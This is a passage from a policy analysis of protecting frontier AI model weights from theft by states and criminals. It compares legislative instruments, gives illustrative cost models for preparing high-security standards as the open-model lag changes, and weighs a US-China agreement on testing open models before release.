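|---|---|---|
| Enforced security standard | Good if it requires SL4 or more and works; poor otherwise | FRONTIER Act, in its July text |
| Conditions on federal purchasing | Fair: agencies can demand high security for models they use | — |
| Industry certification | Poor: strict rules would discourage members | — |
| Voluntary collaboration | Fair: companies need intelligence that only governments have | The two bills on distillation and threat information |
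| Liability | Poor: the theft may stay secret | SAFE AI Act, for models' unintended actions |
| Subsidised security | Good: no company can match a state alone | — |
| Defence against misuse | Good: a repaired flaw stops spies too | Warner's bill |
| Testing before release | Fair: identifies models worth guarding, if it includes internal ones | All three main bills and Warner's |
| International agreement | Poor: the parties may include the thief | — |

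Testing appears in more American proposals than any other instrument. Testing suits a gap of three to nine months reasonably well, provided that the tests cover open models. The proposals do less about theft by states, because they seem to lack both a fixed high standard and money to help companies meet it. A standard that barely slows a state prevents little of the lasting harm.

### Preparing before the gap widens

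Strong security takes years to build, while the gap can change within months. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task, compared with the average of 3.5 months Epoch reported a year later. The two figures come from different methods, but AISI's hacking tests also showed the gap narrowing. It could widen again if chip controls and action against distillation start to work.

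The legislative timetable adds to the delay. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If it were enacted in January 2027, most measures would start in July 2028. A developer that released a model every three months would have released six by then. Developers might need several more years to meet a requirement for SL4.

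A government can deal with this by paying early for preparations without committing to the full cost. Suppose that high security takes three years to build and then costs $1.5 billion a year, including construction. The lag is four months today. After two years, there is a 20% chance that it jumps to 12 months, and otherwise it stays the same. Using the earlier figures with no lasting harm, and assuming one such theft risk a year, security is worth $0.9 billion a year at a four-month lag and $3.3 billion at a 12-month lag. After costs, it loses $0.6 billion a year at the shorter lag and gains $1.8 billion a year at the longer one.

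Now suppose the government can spend $200 million today on designs, a pilot site and trained inspectors, which cuts the later building time from three years to one. Over the next five years, its choices look like this:

| Choice | Net result if the lag grows | Net result if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, and build only if the lag grows | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Prepare now, and build only if the lag grows | $3.4 billion | −$0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
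| Build everything now | $3.6 billion | −$1.2 billion | −$0.2 billion |

Waiting achieves nothing in these five years, because the developers would finish building just as the period ended. Preparing early gives two years of protection if the gap widens and wastes only $200 million if it doesn't. It is the best choice when the chance of a wider gap is between about 6% and 83%. Above that range, the government should build everything now, and below it, the preparations cost more than they are worth on average. These amounts are illustrative, but the result doesn't depend on a precise forecast of the gap.

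Preparations should cover the work that takes longest, such as chip design, and that would be useful under several different laws. A regulator also needs people who know how to inspect an AI data centre, and RAND found that security regimes work less well when their leadership and staff are weak. Before the law requires every developer to adopt security measures, a pilot site would show which ones slow down research.

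There is still a reasonable case for waiting. Designs can become outdated as chips and networks change. If early preparation had only a 50% chance of being useful, the chance of a wider gap would have to be at least 11% to justify it. Costs may also fall. RAND became more optimistic about SL5 between 2024 and 2026, and developers that had tried to build SL5 sites in 2024 might have paid for the wrong equipment.

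Rules that slow research can also narrow the gap that was supposed to justify them. This is a good argument against imposing SL4 on every developer now, but a weak one against a pilot site or a team of inspectors, which would hardly affect researchers' daily work.

The case for waiting for a wider gap also applies mostly to theft by criminals. If a successful state theft would do $50 billion of lasting harm, a standard that works is worth $8.4 billion at a four-month lag, compared with the $1.5 billion annual cost in the example. The government should then wait only if it doubts that the standard would stop a state.

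### What agreement with China could add

The United States can secure its own developers' weights, but it has little control over what Chinese companies publish. The two countries held talks in May 2026 on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. This is a promising subject because both governments have something to lose. A gang can use an open model to attack hospitals or banks in China as easily as in the United States.

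An agreement could require developers in both countries to test open models for the same dangers and delay the release of any that failed. If this lengthened the lag from four months to seven, an American weight-security mandate would be worth $1.8 billion instead of $0.9 billion in the earlier example with no lasting harm. But most of the agreement's benefit might come from keeping the open model itself from criminals for three more months.

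Negotiators could build on Z.ai's framework, which already calls for evaluations before release, with a larger margin of safety for open models. It takes its limits from an earlier framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, covering hacking, biological threats, manipulation and loss of control. American and British testers have measured some of the same abilities. But companies following the same general principles could still disagree about how dangerous a particular model is, so an agreement would need common tests and pass marks.

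Governments could check compliance with such an agreement more easily than with most arms-control treaties. Everyone can see when a company publishes its weights, and foreign testers can then repeat the evaluation. Violations would therefore be easy to discover, but the damage would be hard to undo because people would already have copies. Early notice of major releases would help, as would letting the other country's testers try a model on the developer's servers.

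China would want something in return for restraining its open-weight developers. Open release has helped its companies find customers and investors, so it might ask for more access to American chips, which could make its next models stronger. The United States would also have to restrain its own open-weight developers. Their best model is not far behind the Chinese ones, so if the rules applied only to China, criminals would soon have an American model to use instead. A US law requiring tests before any open release would show China that the United States could keep its commitments.

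Larger groups of countries have found it hard to agree on anything specific. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 ended with a declaration that had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign, according to Özcan and colleagues. The declaration supported open-source AI but did not address the particular risks of the most advanced models. An agreement limited to the few countries that produce such models would be easier to negotiate, but it would need new members whenever a company elsewhere caught up.

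A government might still act alone while these talks continue, because an agreement on criminals and terrorists would do little about theft by states. China could keep dangerous models from gangs and still use its intelligence services to steal American weights. It could not easily prove that it had stopped, and American agencies would be equally reluctant to open their own operations to inspection. An American security standard doesn't depend on trust between the two countries. It also protects unreleased models that only American companies have, for which there is no open release to negotiate.
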